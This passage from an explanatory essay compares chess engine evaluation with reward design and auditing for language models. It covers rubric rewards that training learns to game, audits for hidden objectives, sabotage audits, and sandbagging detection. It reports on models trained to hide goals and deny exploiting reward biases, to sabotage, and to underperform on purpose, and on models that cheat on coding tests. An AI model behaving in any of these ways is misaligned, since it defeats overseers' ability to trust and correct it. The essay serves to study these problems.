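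In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) identified safety-related features in existing reward models, then tested those features by using them to corrupt or clean the training comparisons. This resembles the Chess960 correction, in which the developers changed the data rather than the weights.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers have also gone back to written criteria. A rubric is a checklist for judging answers to a particular question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers use rubrics as rewards for tasks without a checkable answer, and alongside exact checks in mathematics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculated the reward in one version of their method as

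r = Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if another language model, the judge, finds that the answer meets criterion j, and 0 if not. The weight wⱼ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 units, but a safe first dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. A doctor would surely prefer a short answer that shows no calculation but gives the safe dose, explains why it is only a partial correction and warns against overcorrection. That answer scores 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49.

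Rubrics still worked better than a judge's overall mark. The table shows results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, for models trained with different rewards.

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

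In all three rubric versions, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one mark. Gunjal and colleagues found that the weighted sum, like the readable formula in chess, was easier to interpret but less effective overall. The weights also mattered little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

Criteria can be readable without anyone having read them. Language models wrote the medical collection's criteria, which number about 155,000, nearly twenty times the number of features in Deep Blue. A language model also decides whether an answer meets each one. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to give the rewards and to grade the HealthBench answers, so their gains on HealthBench may include mistakes that the model made in both roles. Their smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions are safer evidence because those questions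 have an answer key.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often such a judge is wrong. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria. They also examined the criteria that the judge newly accepted as training went on. All three panel members rejected 39% of these by weight at first, and 65% later. In about a third of the errors, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. With a better judge, the share of false credits stayed between 15% and 21%.

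A better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but those without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### When the sum is the problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this to the weighted sum. Meeting easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one, as in the bicarbonate example, and models learn to meet the easy ones during training. Before any training, the researchers edited answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about one point.

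| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Leave out the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could leave out the most important advice and still score higher by mentioning one more item. This predicted the failure that training then produced. Anyone could run the same test on an unreadable reward model, but here they could also use the formula to explain the result and find a possible repair.

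The repair puts related criteria into groups. A group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. In the bicarbonate example, the three criteria about safe dosing could form one group and the other four could form another. The score of the answer without the safe dose then falls from 0.81 to 0.51, while the short answer's score stays at 0.49. The group scores are still added together, so a strong result in one group can make up for a failure in another.

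The next table shows what happened to a small language model. Coverage is its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote to judge whether an answer gets the main decision right.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. The model trained on grouped criteria wrote about half as much and met both. Its average appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's, although the untrained model's cautious answers left out most of what the detailed criteria required.

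Other researchers have found the same weakness and tried different fixes. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities of the answers got worse while the total score rose, and compared answers with each other on each quality separately. *RubricArmor* (2026) corrects faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the language model never trains on the same rubric twice.

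Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation also let one term make up for another, and its developers corrected the faults they noticed. Its search could exploit those faults during a game, but the evaluation did not train the search to look for them. With rubrics, readable criteria helped people find the cause of a failure but did not prevent the failure.

### Audits for hidden objectives

None of the chess programs was built to hide what it valued. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case of a model that was, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations, and then trained it to exploit these biases and deny doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).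 The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model that anyone can study. Questioning the model revealed almost nothing, even with tricks that had worked on the original. They found a sparse feature that activated when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding needless decimal places. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and they ran no blind audit to test whether it would lead auditors to the model's objective.

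Audits by people are slow, and nobody can repeat one once they know the answer. The AI company Anthropic therefore had AI agents attempt the original audit. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the network's internals and searching its training data made the most difference. However, the researchers developed the agents on the same test, which may have inflated the results.

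*AuditBench* broadens the test to 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An agent that could only chat with the model included the hidden behaviour in its ten guesses in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading a model's internals helped the agent with some models and hindered it with others. In one case, sparse features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was cheating on software tests.

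Success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour, averaging 51.3% across tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool's success with implanted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally in training. In chess, by contrast, the fortress error and Leela's forgotten puzzles arose without anyone planting them, but nothing in the programs acted to conceal them.

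In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own audit process on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). A person working with an auditing agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but averaging the results over about 2,100 conversations obscured that evidence. The saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage, so the test gives little evidence of whether the audit would catch models that had.

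### Build it readable, explain it later, or test it?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones. An explanation that is simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. Someone relying on the explanation cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case. She also argued that when the inputs have clear meanings, readable models often perform about as well as complex ones.

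When fitted to the score from Stockfish's network, the engine's old terms left about half of the variation unexplained, which supports the first argument. The second argument has less support. Chess has meaningful inputs and centuries of theory, yet the networks clearly beat the best handcrafted evaluation, although the two approaches did not have equal data and effort behind them. Stockfish's developers also had little reason to give up strength for legibility, because they wanted to win games. A hospital might accept a loss in performance that they would not. Zhang and colleagues' reward model suggests that this loss can be small, though only the last step of its calculation is readable.

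McGrath and colleagues chose to explain a network after training. They agree that readable models matter when the stakes are high, but point out that people often need to understand a system that already exists, and that the strongest systems are often not the most readable. An explanation can also reveal knowledge that nobody could have written into a readable model, as the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero suggest.

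The best chess evidence for this approach comes from Sandmann and colleagues, whose explanation of Leela's missed sacrifices led to a change that made the network solve more puzzles without retraining. No similar result exists for the value head, which is the closer counterpart of a reward model. McGrath and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations may not match what a network does. They cite a study in which a popular method gave explanations that looked the same for a trained and an untrained network.

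Someone who relies on outcome tests can skip both kinds of explanation. Stockfish's developers have relied on Fishtest for every change of network since 2020, and they fixed the fortress error by removing the network that made it, without ever explaining the mistake. Testing the whole system also catches faults caused by interactions between its parts, which reading the evaluation alone would miss.

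Testing chess evaluations by match results worked because the aim was to win games. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the same judge graded the same medical answers on two sets of criteria, and training appeared to improve the answers under one set but make them much worse under the other. Average results can also hide rare failures, as they did with the two saboteurs and with KataGo, whose weakness didn't show up in ordinary Go matches.

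A language model may also behave differently during a test. Stockfish's network receives only the position, so it evaluates that position the same way in a Fishtest game as in a championship. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose. Several detection methods looked promising, but only after the researchers knew which models had been trained this way.

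In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard it is to tell audit conversations from real use. Tests for cheating on coding tasks scored 4.6% on this measure, and 32.8% when they included system prompts, tools and code from real use. The models cheated about as often in both cases, so the artificial setting did not seem to make them behave better, in these tests at least.
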